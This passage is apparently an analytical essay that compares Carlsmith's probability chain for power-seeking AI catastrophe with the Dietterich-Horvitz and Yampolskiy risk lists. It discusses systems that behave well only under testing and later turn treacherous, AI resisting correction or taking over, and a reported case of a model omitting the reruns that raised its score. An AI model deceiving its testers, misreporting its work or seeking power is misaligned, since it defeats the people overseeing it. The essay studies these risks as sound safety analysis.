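He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He used "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent achieve many kinds of objective, such as money, computers or influence. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.

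| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
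| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, is enough to double the product.

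The damage in the fourth premise is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. On the original figures, the chance of damage on that scale is 14%, and in most of those cases people stop the systems from taking over.

Carlsmith used an analogy to explain why anyone would deploy a system that might seek power. In it, scientists breed chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees start out in a laboratory and cooperate. But a government facing a pandemic, or a company losing to a rival, would find it very hard not to use them, and each use would give them more influence outside the laboratory.

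He also stressed the number of developers. Suppose 20 companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that seeks power. The chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real companies are not independent, since they use similar methods and may all find the problem easy or all find it hard. Still, the example shows how a single premise in a chain can come true in several separate ways.

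### Where the five classes fit

A premise is easier to test if evidence can address it on its own, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, such as the claim that AI systems will know when they are in training. The October classes can be matched to his premises in a similar way.

| October class | Premise it helps to supply | Premise it makes likelier | Harm with no place in the chain |
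|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | None | Disempowerment, if safeguards fail | Accidents caused by faulty software |
| Cybersecurity | None | Disempowerment, because an AI can break into badly protected computers | Attacks by people |
| Sorcerer's Apprentice | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Systems that misread an instruction but are easy to stop |
| Shared autonomy | None | Disempowerment, if the people in charge are unprepared | Crashes during a handover |
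| Socioeconomic impacts | Incentives | High-impact failures, as competitors take more risks | Lost jobs and unequal incomes |

The Sorcerer's Apprentice category contributes most to Carlsmith's argument, which depends on AI systems having "problems with their objectives". But he expected developers to fix much of what worried Dietterich and Horvitz. A system that cannot interpret instructions sensibly, or check with people when it is uncertain, is not very useful, so few companies would knowingly release one. The airport car's flaw, for example, would show up in its first test drive. Such testing would still leave systems that understand their users but behave well only while someone is checking. Carlsmith's chain is mainly about two of the three kinds of instruction failure, the ones that better understanding does not fix.

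Testing connects bugs to the chain of steps, because a high-impact failure requires a system to pass its tests and then behave badly on a later input.

The market pressure that puts taxi drivers out of work also gives companies a reason to build APS systems. Dietterich and Horvitz were concerned about how automation affects workers, but this pressure matters in the chain because it leads companies to deploy systems they do not fully trust.

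None of the classes provides the premise about timelines or the one about catastrophe. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote about systems that society was already coming to rely on, so they didn't need to predict when more capable ones would arrive. They could also treat a car crash as harmful without a theory of humanity's potential.

### Subgoals, deception and irreversible harm

The October list leaves out machines that resist correction and systems that acquire resources as a means to another goal. Five separate remedies could therefore all work on the systems of 2015 without addressing the behaviour that links the steps in Bostrom's account.

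It also has no class for strategic deception. Carlsmith pointed out that a system with long-term objectives may achieve them better if people deploy it, so it has a reason to behave well in tests whatever those objectives are. Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops cooperating a "treacherous turn".

This possibility weakens the evidence from testing. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system has a dangerous objective, and it passes 300 tests. If a dangerous system would give itself away in 1% of tests, the chance that this one is dangerous falls to

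(0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰) / (0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%.

If a dangerous system can recognise tests and always behaves safely during them, the chance stays at 10% after 300 tests or 300,000. The 3/n rule does not help, because it assumes that a system fails as often in tests as in use.

A theory is hard to refute if it holds that good behaviour is no evidence of good objectives, and this is a weakness. Carlsmith was more cautious, calling deception "a fairly specific behavior" because the system has to care about what happens after the tests, gain from being deployed and escape detection. He also expected weaker systems to deceive clumsily first, as children do. There were signs of this by 2026, such as the report in which GPT-5.6 Sol left out the reruns that had improved its score. Catching clumsy deception is encouraging, but it does not show that people would catch deception by a more capable system.

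Dietterich and Horvitz also leave out irreversibility. Their remedies mostly suit harms that people can find and repair, as Waymo did when it recalled its cars. Carlsmith thought such correction might also work for APS systems. After a frightening failure, governments could pass laws or ban some systems, and he noted that nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But a power-seeking system, unlike radioactive contamination, would work against the people cleaning up after it. Correction could also fail if abilities grow too quickly, cautious companies fall behind reckless ones, or a system behaves well for years after its release.

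### Harm that accumulates

The chain covers only harms that involve a system seeking power. It excludes the death of the woman in Tempe, and it would exclude a hospital losing its records to a criminal using AI. Carlsmith chose this limit deliberately, describing his subject as "a very specific type of worry". His 5% is therefore not an estimate of the total danger from AI, or even of the total risk of existential catastrophe.

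*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that smaller ethical and social harms could build up until they pass a critical threshold and lead to an existential catastrophe. On the usual view, which the paper attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord among others, such a catastrophe is a single decisive event. If the paper is right, a list of risks could also describe a route to catastrophe.

Moderate harms would have to make one another worse to end civilisation, because five separate ones would add up only to a large harm. For example, cyberattacks that disrupt a country's hospitals and banks might do much more damage if its people had already lost the skills to run these institutions without AI. Estimating the probability of such an accumulation requires saying how one harm leads to the next, which makes the account partly a chain of steps again.

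### Dangerous resources and missile defence

The October article's scenario of an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources fits neither the five classes nor Carlsmith's chain. Dietterich and Horvitz's examples of such resources included weapons, financial markets, machines that make biological molecules, and "generalized task markets", in which software can assign work to people as well as machines.

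Carlsmith's list of ways an AI could gain power includes some of the resources in the October article, such as biological weapons and people paid to do its work. In his scenarios the system obtains them against people's wishes, whereas in the article people give them to it.

Bundy's example of the American "Star Wars" missile defence plan shows how little intelligence such a disaster would take. Suppose a warning system checks for missiles once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so there will be a false alarm about every two years. If a person catches 99 out of 100 of them, a mistaken response will happen about once in 190 years. If the system has to fire within seconds, nobody has time to catch any, so every false alarm will lead to a mistaken response.

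Bundy and colleagues from Edinburgh met British defence ministry scientists working on the programme, who admitted that they shared this analysis. The American government later turned the plan into what Bundy called a saner programme. He saw a similar weakness in the "flash crash" of 2010, which showed how vulnerable society was to very fast automated trading.

The missile defence system is not an APS system by Carlsmith's definition, because it has no strategic awareness and pursues no goals. He set such systems aside because the harm they do is "more easily limited by the power they already have", and because they do not resist when people try to stop them. Those are good reasons to worry less about a faulty delivery robot, but they do not apply to a system that already controls missiles, which has enough power to cause a catastrophe before anyone can stop it.

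This danger is arguably much easier to avoid, because governments only have to keep such systems away from the weapons, as they did in this case after computer scientists objected. But every faster weapon can bring back the pressure to respond within seconds, which resembles the competitive pressure in Carlsmith's premises.

Neither the October scenario nor Bundy's example requires superintelligence, so doubts about an intelligence explosion are no reason to give either one a low priority. Dietterich and Horvitz nevertheless discussed the dangerous resources with superintelligence rather than with the near-term risks.

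### Yampolskiy's pathways

It would be easy to conclude that people who fear catastrophe write chains and people who do not write lists. A paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy from November 2015, a month after the October article, is a counterexample. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, took human extinction seriously and had funding from Musk's donation, but he wrote a list. He sorted dangerous systems by when they become dangerous and by what makes them so, which gives eight pathways. These are some of his examples:

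| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a cyberweapon | A hacker reverses an objective, so a system meant to cure cancer causes it |
| By mistake | Designers choose goals that ignore human safety | The system mishears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" |
| Environment | People run an AI they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips one bit in the system's memory |
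| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | The system pretends to be harmless for years, then takes over |

Yampolskiy thought the film plot in which robots become self-aware and rebel was probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. He considered AI most dangerous when somebody makes it malevolent on purpose, because the designer can also build in every other kind of fault. He added that critics who dismiss the dangers of AI as accidental side effects have no answer to a system that is dangerous by design. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which builds on the taxonomy, compares the study of malevolent AI to a doctor's study of how diseases spread.

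This attacker is missing from the October list and from Carlsmith's chain. Yampolskiy, however, includes no pathway for a bad handover between a person and a machine, and he called technological unemployment "a mild type of danger". The two lists, both from the same autumn, thus differ in what they include at least as much as either differs from a chain.

Like the October list, his table also fails to show how much more some risks matter than others. It gives a cosmic ray as much space as a military programme, and he assigned no probabilities. Even so, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used the table as the starting point for classifying risks by cause, partly because it was simple and widely cited.

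### Facts, probabilities and priorities

The two approaches disagree little about established facts. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that people might lose control of AI and wanted researchers to study how that could happen. If their complexity argument against an intelligence explosion were right, Bostrom's fourth step would be much weaker. None of Carlsmith's premises requires an explosion, however. A slower rise in ability would mainly give people more time to correct failures, which would lower Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the disempowerment premise.

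They disagree more about probabilities, although the comparison is rough because Dietterich and Horvitz gave only the words "very small and far in the future". If this meant one in a thousand, a reader in 2015 could have reached the same figure by using Carlsmith's probabilities for his other premises and putting the chance of APS systems by 2070 at about 1.3%. That would have been a bold forecast even then, but it fit the slow progress that Dietterich and Horvitz described.

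That way of reaching a low number had almost disappeared by December 2026, because AI agents were planning and carrying out attacks on hardened networks and companies were competing to deploy such agents. If the premises about timelines and incentives are taken as true, Carlsmith's original figures for the other four give 9.9%. Getting back to one in a thousand would require probabilities of roughly 9% for alignment difficulty, 14% for high-impact failures and 9% for disempowerment. The 9.9% is not a forecast either, because Carlsmith chose those figures when he thought APS systems might be decades away. Their early arrival leaves less time to learn how to align them, but failures in weaker systems have also given people some warning.

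Some skeptics do doubt the later steps most. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported the probabilities that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave his premises when the company Good Judgment put the premises to them. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he had, at 80%, 90% and 58%, and the last three much lower ones, at 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. They thus expected people to build dangerous systems but also to contain them. Horvitz was optimistic in 2015 for much the same reason.

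Part of the difference over catastrophe is about ethics rather than prediction. Carlsmith regarded the last premise as largely ethical, since it depends on how good or bad a future run by AI systems would be.

The superforecasters' answers also show that the form of an argument can affect the estimate. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked for the overall probability directly. Carlsmith had warned that this could happen because people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises are true, and many are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot get more than about 53% from six premises, however strong the evidence. A catastrophe can also happen in ways that the premises do not cover, so the product is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith had in mind.

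The accounts disagree most clearly about what to work on first, and a chain of steps gives less guidance on this than it may seem to. Carlsmith did not discuss which measures would reduce the risk or how they compare with other work. His arithmetic implies that halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, so the best premise to work on is the one whose probability is easiest to lower. Better computer security may be a good choice, because it makes disempowerment less likely and also stops ordinary criminals. Research on how to specify objectives helps with both the Sorcerer's Apprentice and alignment difficulty.

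Other work reduces risk under only one of the two accounts. Earlier alerts for drivers prevent crashes, and some policies share the gains from automation, but both have almost no effect on Carlsmith's total. Methods for telling whether a model is deceiving its testers would lower his total, but no item on the October list requires them. Researchers who followed the list would probably have started developing these methods only after a system had deceived someone.
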